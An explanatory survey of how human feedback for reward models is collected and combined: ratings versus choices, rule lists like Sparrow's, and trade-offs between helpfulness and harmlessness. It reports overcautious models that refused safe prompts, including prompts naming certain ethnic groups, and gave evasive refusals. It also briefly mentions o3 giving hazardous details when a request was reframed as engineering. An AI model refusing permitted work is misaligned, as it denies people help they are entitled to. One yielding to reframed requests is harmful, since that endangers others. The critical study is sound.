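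Developers can also recombine separate scores. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) used the HelpSteer2 ratings to define many different targets for a model, then tested how well models could adapt to each. Such targets require separate scores, which a record of overall choices does not contain. *ORBIT* (2026), which steers a model's behaviour without retraining it, still used three of Nvidia's attributes as its goals: more helpfulness, more coherence and less verbosity.

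### Would a simple choice work better?

Annotators can instead compare two whole answers and choose the better one. If ratings and comparisons measured the same thing, the response with the higher rating would also win the comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences* by independently collecting ratings from 1 to 7 and direct choices for the same pairs of responses.

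For 500 pairs judged by people, the two formats gave the same result only 41% of the time. Most of the disagreements involved a tie, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner in 45% of pairs. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of pairs, but that is still about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner. The responses in inconsistent pairs tended to be close in quality, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people then rely on one aspect to decide. In one of their examples, people who chose between two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. People who rated the responses separately marked the denser one down heavily, partly because it seemed to ignore the instructions.

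The format also affected which model looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings by GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its choices between responses, then used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people compared responses directly, selecting with the choice-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points compared with an unselected response, and selecting with the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained model. A developer who compares formats using only one kind of test may therefore favour the format that resembles the test.

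Another weakness of ratings is that people use the scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared ratings with direct choices for aesthetic judgements. Annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at either end of the five-point scale ranged from 10% to 81%. A 3 from one person may therefore mean the same as a 4 from another. Annotators who made direct choices agreed better with the group's overall ranking. The study did not cover written answers, but the problem does not seem specific to aesthetics.

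*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides the fairest comparison of ratings and pairwise choices for written answers. When Nvidia collected the HelpSteer2 ratings, it also asked the annotators to choose between the two responses they had just rated and to give a reason. They could call either response slightly better, better or much better, or declare that neither was valid. They could not call a tie, because the team wanted them to look closely at small differences. Both formats used the same prompts and responses, so these could not explain differences between the resulting reward models.

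To combine the choices, the team gave them values from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), took the three values closest together, and rounded their average. Values of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0. The team excluded such pairs from training, whereas a simple majority vote, like the one for LaMDA, would have chosen Response 1. The team also excluded pairs where even the three closest values were more than 2 apart. The kappa for the raw choices was 0.49, so choosing was not much easier to agree on than rating, at least when annotators also had to state how strong their preference was. The kappa rose to 0.88 for the 7,118 pairs that remained after the exclusions.

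When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-level scale cannot separate two responses that both deserve a 3. Otherwise the choices and ratings matched closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in ratings. This is much closer agreement than Bansal and colleagues found, perhaps because the same people had rated the responses just before choosing, and because the team filtered out so much disagreement.

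The team then trained reward models on each kind of data, all from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs. For each pair, the reward model must score the better response higher.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score (2024) |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
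| Choices, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

The way training used the strength of a preference mattered more than the format. Suppose an annotator called one response "much better" (strength 3) and the reward model scores it 1 point above the other. The ordinary loss is 0.31. Meta, for Llama 2, subtracted the strength as a margin, which raises the loss to 2.13 because the model has to separate the two responses by more than 3 points. The Nvidia team multiplied the ordinary loss by 3, giving 0.94. The pair then counts three times as much as a slight preference, but the scores don't have to be any particular distance apart.

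When choices were weighted by strength of preference, reward models trained on them scored within 0.3 points of those trained on helpfulness ratings, too small a difference to favour either format. Ratings kept up even though RewardBench consists of comparisons, which should favour choices if it favours either. Training on both gave the best results, and the score reached 94.1 after a final adjustment that moved the model's parameters a little further in the direction training had taken them. Rating all five attributes instead of helpfulness alone lowered the score slightly, so the extra questions made the reward model easier to interpret but not more accurate on this test.

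Training on choices instead of ratings deprives a developer of an absolute standard. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt. The team's best model gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7 on RewardBench, and a score of −5 can't be interpreted without knowing what other responses to the same prompt received. A model trained on ratings predicts a number between 0 and 4, where 3 means mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful, so a developer can filter a large dataset for good responses by setting a threshold at 3. With a choice-trained model, the developer can only keep the best response to each prompt, even if all of them are bad.

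### Choices with reasons

For its next and largest dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Nvidia asked annotators to choose between responses (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Annotators used the same options as before and had to justify each choice in one or two sentences. Almost half of the 40,476 comparisons covered general requests. The rest were 8,857 on programming, 8,063 in languages other than English and 4,918 on science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

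Harder tasks required annotators with specific qualifications. They needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge other languages. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. They could search the internet to check claims but could not use language models. The team also adapted the question to each task. For code, annotators had to consider whether the response included enough comments for a reader to follow it, and for other languages they had to penalize replies in the wrong language.

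After filtering, the kappa was 0.89. Yet annotators from one contractor often called a response "better", while those from the other, who judged the multilingual tasks, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained their staff differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. If the difference came from training, asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response brings back some of the problems with rating scales.

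Reward models trained on these choices scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about 10 points above the best earlier results. The team switched to these harder tests because leading models now scored above 95% on RewardBench and some of its pairs contained clues to the correct answer, such as different formats for correct and incorrect mathematical answers.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the Nvidia team, turned annotators' longer written feedback on individual responses into yes-or-no questions. If an annotator wrote that a piece of code solved the problem but lacked comments, a language model extracted the principle "includes inline comments" with the answer no. Earlier attempts to learn from written reasons had disappointed. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, a model that learned to write out an annotator's justification before choosing a response scored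 88.1 on RewardBench, while a similar model that learned only to name the winner scored 90.0.

This is close to LaMDA's format, except that the questions come from what annotators chose to mention rather than from a fixed list. The team prefers yes or no to a five-point scale because people disagree about what a 3 means and find it harder to separate "concise" from "very concise" than from "not concise". They discarded the 14% of principles that a response only partly fulfilled, then kept a principle only if every other annotator of that response had raised a similar one. About 100,000 of 1.2 million remained. When three volunteers checked a sample against the original comments, their majority view matched the extracted principle and answer 89% of the time.

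The resulting reward model takes a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts yes or no. Its score is the natural log of the probability of yes minus the natural log of the probability of no, so a 90% chance of yes gives about 2.2 and an even chance gives 0. A score of 0 has no such meaning in a reward model trained on choices between responses.

This model scored 83.6 on RM-Bench and 76.3 on JudgeBench, while a model trained on choices between the same responses scored 78.5 and 68.9. But the researchers had given the first model the principle that best fitted each type of test question, whereas the choice-trained model received no such hint. When they gave the first model "accuracy of information" every time, its scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9. Most of its advantage on JudgeBench therefore came from matching the principle to the type of question.

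## How specific should the rules be?

Nvidia's annotators answered questions as broad as how helpful a response was and as narrow as whether a piece of code had enough comments. Careful annotators can disagree on a broad question because each has to decide what it covers. They agree more easily on narrow questions, but those only cover faults that the question's author thought of. DeepMind compared the two kinds directly in its 2022 work on Sparrow. Newer models have long overtaken Sparrow, but the comparison is still useful because people did the judging and the team looked at what each kind of rule missed.

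### From three goals to 23 rules

Glaese and colleagues broke Sparrow's three goals (to be helpful, correct and harmless) into 23 short rules. The rules forbid, for example, making threats, using stereotypes, giving medical advice, claiming to have a body and drifting off topic. For the rules about harm, the team consulted experts and drew on earlier studies of what can go wrong with language models. One of the 23 is a general rule against causing harm, which the team added to compare with the more specific rules.

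Each rule had to make sense on its own, so an annotator could judge a dialogue against one rule without reading the other 22. This also let the team give a model the same sentence the annotator had read.

Annotators did two tasks. In the first, they read an unfinished conversation with several possible next replies and chose the best one. These choices trained a standard preference reward model. In the second, an annotator received one rule, chatted with Sparrow while trying to get it to break that rule, and then judged whether it had.

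The second task produces violations that are rare in ordinary conversations. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators check InstructGPT's responses for narrow faults such as violent content. Most of these faults appeared too rarely in responses to real requests to show a statistically significant difference between models, and a classifier would also have had few examples to learn from.

DeepMind trained a rule reward model on the judgements from the second task. It takes in a dialogue and the text of a rule, and estimates the probability that Sparrow breaks that rule anywhere in the dialogue. If a user complains of a headache and Sparrow tells them how many ibuprofen tablets to take, the estimate should be high for the rule against medical advice and close to zero for the rule against threats. One model can handle all the rules because the rule is part of its input. Developers can also see which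 rule a reply seems to break, which they could not tell from LaMDA's single safety score.

### Specific rules against one general rule

To find out whether the specific rules were worth the trouble, Glaese and colleagues also had annotators probe the model using only the general rule against harm. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

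Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.53 when annotators judged specific rules and 0.37 when they judged harm in general, which means they disagreed 47% and 63% as much as chance would predict, respectively. Neither alpha is high, so even short rules left a good deal of room for interpretation.

The team then trained classifiers on each kind of judgement and compared them by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher violation score to a randomly chosen dialogue that breaks a rule than to a randomly chosen one that does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

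| Measure (2022) | Specific rules | One general harm rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators (alpha) | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Classifier AUC, all the data | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Classifier AUC, half the data | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The classifier for specific rules did better with half the data than the general one with all of it. This is a strong argument for specific rules for a developer who pays for every judgement.

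The ibuprofen reply suggests why people agree more about specific rules. Annotators can tell from the text whether the reply gives medical advice, but whether it is harmful depends on the user's age, stomach and other medicines, which they don't know. The specific rule replaces the original question with an easier one, and the two can have different answers. For example, repeating the dose printed on the packet breaks the rule but probably hurts nobody. Alpha measures how consistently annotators applied the rule, so it would be just as high for a clear rule that had little to do with harm.

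OpenAI had already run into the same problem early in the InstructGPT project, when annotators marked whether a response was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped this label because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. For example, toxic text does harm in a chatbot but may be useful for training a system that detects it. Guessing the use was even harder because many prompts came from people trying out the model on a test page, not from a finished product.

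The team replaced the label with narrower yes-or-no questions. Annotators judged whether a response denigrated a protected class, whether it contained sexual or violent content, and whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant. The last question is still fairly vague, but it gives annotators a setting to imagine. The team also kept a question about harmful advice, which requires some of the same guesswork as the label.

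### What the specific rules missed

In at least 19 of the 566 dialogues where annotators probed with the general rule, they exposed a harm that none of the specific rules covered. (The paper also gives the number of dialogues as 540; either way, the share is between 3% and 4%.) That share is small, but a developer who asked only about the specific rules would have had no label for these cases. A general question can therefore help in drafting the specific rules, because dialogues that annotators call harmful but that break no specific rule show where a new one is needed.

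After training, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of dialogues in which annotators tried to make it do so. The rate in ordinary use was presumably lower, but the 8% figure covers only the first 18 rules and excludes harms that no rule addressed.

Training also failed to reduce violations of some rules, including those against stereotypes and medical advice. Sparrow could search the web to make its answers more correct, but Glaese and colleagues suggested that it sometimes found convincing medical advice or stereotyped jokes there, which apparently made these rules easier to break.

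Annotators judged one dialogue at a time, so no rule could help them detect bias that appears only across many answers. The team tested Sparrow on questions that the accompanying text does not settle. For instance, a text might mention an old man and a young man in a phone shop, and the question might be which of them is bad with technology. The right answer is that there is no way to tell from the text. After training, Sparrow gave that kind of answer less often, and its guesses leaned towards the stereotype. An annotator who saw it pick the old man once could hardly call that a pattern, so developers have to test for this bias separately.

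### How a long list can hide a violation

Specific rules create another difficulty when a developer combines them into one score. Sparrow generates several candidate replies, and the system ranks them by this formula, where n is the number of rules:

score = sigmoid(preference score − average preference score) × (rule score 1 × … × rule score n)^(1/n)

The preference score predicts how much annotators would like the reply. Each rule score is the estimated probability that the reply follows the rule. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule scores, so it is 0.95 for a reply that scores 0.95 on every rule, however many rules there are.

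Here is an example of two candidate answers, with invented numbers and an average preference score of 0. Annotators would like answer A, which has a preference score of +1, but it probably breaks one rule, on which it scores 0.2. It scores 0.95 on every other rule. Answer B has a preference score of 0 and scores 0.95 on every rule.

| | Preference factor | Rule factor, 23 rules | Score, 23 rules | Rule factor, 3 rules | Score, 3 rules |
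|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Answer B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

B wins with three rules, but A wins with five and wins comfortably with 23, although neither answer has changed. With 23 rules, A follows 22, so the one it breaks has little effect on its average. A would still win with 23 rules if its score on the broken rule were 0.001, which would mean that the rule reward model was virtually certain of a violation.

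The nth root causes this dilution. If the formula just multiplied the rule scores, A's total would be about 31% of B's for any number of rules. But small differences compound in a plain product. A reply that scored 0.90 on all 23 rules would get less than a third of the rule factor of one that scored 0.95 on all of them, even though a gap of 0.05 may be only noise. Another option is to discard any candidate that falls below a threshold on any single rule, much as LaMDA did with its one safety score. That would remove A, but a single bad estimate could also remove a good reply.

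Adding rules to fill the gaps that those 19 dialogues exposed therefore weakens every existing rule, unless the developer also changes the formula.

### Leaving the decision to annotators

Some developers give annotators very little guidance. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, told annotators that "helpful" meant whichever answer they personally found more useful. Anthropic had also left "helpful" and "harmless" largely undefined for its annotators in 2022. Lambert's instructions named only a few faults, such as offering to do the task without doing it, or breaking off mid-word. Annotators recorded their preference on a scale from 1 to 8. Those who thought the responses equally good had to choose 4 or 5, which also meant a slight preference, so the data don't distinguish ties from slight preferences.

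Annotators can't misapply Lambert's definition, because they are the authorities on what they find useful. The definition works well for a developer who wants to know what people like, but less well for one who has a particular standard in mind, since an annotator who enjoys a confident but false answer has followed the instruction correctly.

Two years later, Wang and colleagues gave the annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference much more to do. The annotators first flagged invalid tasks, then rated each response on five qualities and wrote 50 to 250 words to justify its helpfulness score, without mentioning the other response. Their last step was still an overall judgement of which response they preferred, but they made it after considering each quality separately.

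Guidelines can also define the qualities closely but leave their relative importance open. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared long research reports on four defined dimensions. Before starting, they had to match at least 80% of the researchers' choices on 20 practice pairs and discuss the results with a lead annotator. The guidelines set no weights for the four dimensions because the researchers wanted the data to capture how people trade them off for different questions, which fixed weights would have prevented.

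### Does more detail help a model that judges?

Much of the recent evidence comes from experiments in which a language model reads the guidelines, which makes it easy to try many versions. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic gave the judging model a single general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest dialogue models trained this way became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, even though the principle does not mention power. Longer lists of principles still gave the researchers finer control over particular harms. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal reading of the experiment, adds that a vague principle reduces transparency, because people cannot predict how a model will apply it.

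More detailed rules can even make the resulting data worse. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judge responses to the same prompts under six sets of instructions. They then trained a smaller model on 30,000 preference pairs from each set and tested it on conversation, reasoning, mathematics and code benchmarks.

| Instructions to the judging model | Average score after training |
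|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 |
| Compare two responses and explain, no guidelines | 41.75 |
| Compare and explain, coarse guidelines | 41.23 |
| Compare and explain, fine-grained guidelines | 40.33 |
| Score one response at a time, no guidelines | 43.45 |

He and colleagues suspect that a checklist narrows what the judge considers. Their result is a reason not to add detail for its own sake, but it is weaker evidence against rules like Sparrow's. Language models wrote the fine-grained guidelines for each type of task, whereas DeepMind wrote Sparrow's rules to target particular faults. The benchmarks also measure general ability, which a general judgement may well be the best way to assess. The loss from fine-grained guidelines was about one point, while even the worst set of instructions improved the starting model by more than six.

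The effect of detail also depends on the quality being judged. *CQA-Eval* (2025) compared instructions for judging long answers to medical questions as a whole (coarse) or sentence by sentence (fine-grained). With a three-point scale, the fine-grained instructions brought GPT-4o's judgements of correctness closer to those of medical experts. For relevance, the coarse instructions worked better. This makes sense because a sentence can be wrong by itself, but its relevance depends on the question and the rest of the answer.

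### When the rule runs to 300 lines

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026), from Cisco, uses much more detailed rules than Sparrow's one-sentence ones. Each category of harm has its own document, with required elements, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. The harassment document runs to more than 300 lines. Berlin and Swanda wanted to settle in advance what counts as harassment, so they treated disagreement between judges as a sign of a gap in the document. Under Lambert's instructions, the same disagreement would just show that people like different things.

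Six language models labelled real ChatGPT conversations twice, once using a paragraph-long definition and once using the full document. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled harassing intent differently in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations with the paragraph, but in only 0.4 with the document. The difference was smaller for hate speech, where conflicting labels for intent from Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 1.5 to 0.4 per 1,000, because a short definition already settles most cases.

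Part of the 57-fold drop may come from narrowing the category. The long documents exclude, for instance, abuse in fiction with no real target and hostility towards the AI, so the models have fewer conversations to flag and fewer chances to disagree. Suppose two judges each flag 30 conversations in 1,000 at random. They will disagree on about 58. If they each flag only one at random, they will disagree on about two, although their agreement is still no better than chance. Alpha, which corrects for chance, would be around 0 in both cases, but Berlin and Swanda report uncorrected rates. They do have some evidence that accuracy improved, because successive revisions of the harassment document raised its F1 score from 0.47 to 0.65. F1 combines the share of flagged conversations that deserved a flag with the share of deserving conversations that got one.

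People found the long documents harder to use. On 392 test conversations, three human annotators disagreed about non-violent criminal intent in 30.1% of cases, compared with 8.4% for three language models reading the same document. For harassment, the gap was much smaller, at 4.3% to 3.8%. Some annotators marked a conversation only under a related category, such as financial harm, when they should also have marked it as non-violent crime. Others flagged death threats with no identifiable target, although the document required one. Berlin and Swanda argue that nobody can keep so many rulings in mind while labelling.

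That is plausible, but their annotators never worked from the short definitions, so the experiment does not show that the document's length made people less consistent. Sparrow's annotators had an easier job anyway, because each considered only one short rule at a time.

Small models also did poorly with the long documents. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, GPT-5.4 Nano flagged too much, often because of an alarming word that an exclusion covered.

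Even the strongest models disagreed 191 times. When Berlin and Swanda checked a sample, they found that the models had usually read the document correctly but cited different passages. For example, one passage might count any slur as harmful content, while another exempted educational discussion. A human adjudicator could settle such a case only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the 300 lines of rules had not specified.

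## What should happen when usefulness, truth and safety conflict?

Even with detailed rules, annotators need to know what to do when the more useful answer breaks a rule or gets a fact wrong. For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when comparing answers for the training data. In the final evaluations, they told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the team "really" cared about.

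### A rule with an exception

In the final evaluations, annotators had to rate the more truthful and harmless answer higher in most cases. The more helpful answer won only if it met three conditions:

- It was much more helpful than the other answer.
- It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task lay outside high-stakes domains, such as loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice.

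Suppose someone asks how to take paracetamol for a fever. Answer A gives the usual adult dose, the daily maximum and a warning that many cold remedies also contain the drug, but it gives the minimum gap between doses as three hours instead of four. Answer B gives only the correct minimum gap and advice to follow the packet. An annotator may find A much more helpful and only slightly wrong, but must still prefer B because this is medical advice.

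Suppose someone wants a plan for three days in Rome. Answer A sets out each day with walking routes and places to eat, but gets one museum's closing day wrong. Answer B only names four famous sights, all correctly. A is the better answer because it is much more helpful, the mistake is slight and little is at stake. If A had included a museum that doesn't exist, some annotators would no longer consider the error slight and would have to choose B.

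Without the exception, the smallest error would outweigh any amount of help, and "I don't know" would rank above many useful answers. But the exception leaves annotators to decide for themselves what "much" and "slightly" mean. If two answers were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or recorded a tie if they could not tell. For borderline cases, they asked themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

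If helpfulness comes first, as in the training data, answer A would probably win both comparisons. The reward model would then learn from a pair in which the "chosen" answer gives the wrong gap between doses.

The team knew about this mismatch and left it for later work. Putting safety first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, again without knowing how someone would use the text. Applications also carry different levels of risk, so the team thought developers would probably want to adjust what a model refuses for each one. And a model trained to refuse might overgeneralize and refuse innocuous requests. Without that training, though, the models usually followed instructions even when this could do harm, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps their models' greatest limitation. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much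 more toxic than GPT-3's.

### How annotators came to reward evasion

In the same year, Anthropic collected separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so that annotators would not have to weigh the two aims against each other. For the helpfulness set, annotators asked a model for help with any text-based task, saw two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke the model, for example into helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. The conversation continued from the chosen reply, so annotators could explore how badly the model might behave. They made about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, largely using their own ideas of what the two words meant.

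A preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense, because a model that has only learned to reward help will score the reply that helps with the robbery higher. Preference models trained on both sets learned to reward both helping with ordinary requests and politely refusing harmful ones. Larger models did better on both sets.

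Reinforcement learning made some early assistants far too cautious. They recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The Anthropic team thought this happened because harmlessness was easier to learn than helpfulness. A model can get a very good harmlessness score just by recognizing harmful requests and replying "I can't answer that", whereas being helpful takes much more skill.

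Asking annotators to choose the worse reply added to the problem. Each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so the data contained few examples of sophisticated responses to harmful requests. The team wanted what it called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. As a partial remedy, the team used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. It also advised other developers to have annotators choose the better reply.

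*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) blamed the evasiveness on annotators who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. In this later project, Anthropic replaced the human harmlessness labels with AI feedback. It also told the annotators who tested the finished models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, the one that explained the harm. This instruction applied only to the tests, and the human preference data was older, so preference models trained on that data probably still rewarded evasion.

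Under the new instruction to annotators, the measured difference in harmlessness between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless was much smaller than in the earlier paper. Bai and colleagues suspected that the instruction had lowered the second model's score by leading annotators to mark down its evasive refusals. A "harmlessness" score from these tests therefore partly reflects helpfulness and cannot be compared directly with the earlier scores.

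The model trained with AI feedback was almost never evasive, but with too much training it answered most provocations with stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### What an audit of the data found

Anthropic published its comparisons, and other developers have used them to train more than 200 models. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined the harmlessness set. They read 400 conversations to develop categories, then labelled a random tenth of the set, about 4,200 conversations, looking in each at the reply that counted as more harmless.

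| The reply that counted as more harmless | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, a misunderstanding, or a repeat of the question | 44.5% |
| Harmful: complies, or expresses harmful opinions about minorities, but the alternative was worse | 43.7% |

The researchers labelled the conversations themselves, and each only once, so another team might label some differently. But that team would have to disagree with the researchers very often to conclude that most of the preferred replies were good.

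A reward model can still learn from these pairs which kind of reply is worse, since "chosen" only means better than the alternative. Fine-tuning a model on the chosen replies is riskier, because the model imitates them directly.

Chehbouni and colleagues did this, then applied direct preference optimization. They used three small, older models that had not had extensive safety training, so that any new caution would come from Anthropic's data. After training on the helpfulness set alone, the models refused almost no prompts. With the harmlessness set added, they refused 44% to 63% of unsafe prompts, but also 16% to 34% of safe ones. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so these figures probably count some confused replies as refusals.

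Refusals also depended on whom a prompt mentioned. The model based on GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts containing "African American", compared with 30% of those containing "young". "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness set, while "young" and "old" were more common in the helpfulness set, so a model could learn to associate some groups' names with danger. When the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, two of the three models refused fewer safe prompts. But all three also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so some of the improvement may be due to the models refusing less overall.

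Anthropic anticipated part of this criticism in its 2022 paper, warning that choosing the more harmful reply was "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". But Chehbouni and colleagues found that later researchers had largely overlooked this warning. Half of the 100 prominent papers they surveyed that cite Anthropic's work mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, which researchers tend to treat as an unavoidable part of making models safe. Some conflicts are unavoidable, as when a user asks for instructions for killing someone. But refusing a harmless question because it mentions an ethnic group makes the model less helpful without making anyone safer.

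### One reward or two

A developer who trains a single reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons can adjust the balance between them only indirectly, by changing the proportions of the data. Anthropic's larger models had performed well when trained on such mixtures, but *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that mixed reward models did not consistently match those trained for a single aim. It also found that the two aims did not always conflict, since reward models trained on harmlessness did better than those trained on helpfulness on adversarial tests of helpfulness, which penalize answers that look useful but are imprecise.

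*Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models for Meta's chat models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, with overlapping training data. Half of the helpfulness model's data came from Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, and the other half from its safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model was trained mainly on safety comparisons, including Anthropic's harmlessness set, with 10% helpfulness data mixed in. As with Sparrow's separate scores, the developer still has to combine the two models' scores.

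*Safe RLHF* (2023) does this with a limit on harm. Annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and their judgements train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The answering model then learns to get the highest average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. In simplified form, training uses the score:

score = reward − λ × cost

Suppose a detailed answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and a cautious answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. The detailed answer scores higher when λ is 0.5 (2.5 against 1), but the cautious answer scores higher when λ is 3 (1 against 0). The algorithm raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below, so the developer chooses an acceptable level of harm instead of guessing the weight.

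An average can hide a rare but serious failure. If the limit is 0.1, a model passes when 99 answers have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 9, because the average is 0.09. Training also doesn't formally guarantee that the model stays within the limit even on average, a gap that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tries to close. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another variant that constrains the whole distribution of costs, not just the average. The paper's own method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model is writing. A developer could then, in principle, choose a stricter setting for a medical service than for a tool that helps novelists, which is close to what the InstructGPT team had wanted.

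Recent measurements still show a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models with five weightings of the two aims. Methods that maximized harmlessness usually made the models much less helpful, while the paper's own method produced models that were slightly less harmless but much more helpful.

Some of the conflict may come from the questions used in training. Huang (2026) argues in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that many prompts let a model do well on only one aim. In Anthropic's data, for example, the helpfulness conversations were often about cooking, history or holidays, and the harmlessness conversations were often about crime or slurs. A model trained on such prompts gets little practice at being useful and careful at once. Huang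 rewrote single-aim prompts to involve several aims and reports an average gain of 4.6% in overall reward when training for all of them together. The gain is modest, but it suggests that better questions can reduce a conflict that developers might otherwise try to settle by adjusting the weight given to each aim.

### Part of an answer instead of a refusal

All these methods work only if the candidates include a good answer. If the only candidates are full instructions and "I can't help with that", no weighting will produce a reply that is both useful and safe. OpenAI's safe-completion training is meant to supply such a reply.

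*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) begins with a weakness in models trained to either comply or refuse. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when a user framed igniting a firework compound remotely as an engineering problem, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. Its response depended on the user's apparent intent, although the danger came from the information in the answer.

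The new training begins with examples of three kinds of response. The model answers harmless questions in full. When a subject is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general information without operational detail. When it cannot safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why, and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

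An answer can earn a high helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of the methods car thieves use but not practical guidance. Here are four possible answers to a question about those methods, with invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average |
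|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Overview, with advice for car owners | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| The same overview plus a borderline technical detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

If OpenAI averaged the two scores, the instructions would score almost as high as the refusal. Multiplying them gives the instructions zero, however helpful they are. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness within strict safety limits, but the formula is slightly more lenient. The last answer narrowly outscores the fully safe overview because its extra helpfulness outweighs a mild violation. To prevent this, the safety score has to fall steeply as soon as an answer becomes borderline.

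The user's intent still matters when they say they want to cause harm. Under the policy, the model should refuse to give someone who says they want to blow up a building even general information that it could give to others.

The study compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their safety training, while o3 and GPT-5 Thinking also differed in architecture, data and general ability. For 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts on illicit behaviour, three to five people judged each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy.

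| Human judgements (2025) | Refusal training | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answer is safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: answer is the more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answer is safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answer is the more helpful | 32% | 56% |

These human judgements are better evidence of helpfulness than the team's automatic scores. On the automatic scale, a bare refusal scored 1 out of 4 and a reply with concrete alternatives scored 3, so the scoring rewarded much the same behaviour as the training. The human reviewers could have judged the alternatives useless, but they mostly did not.

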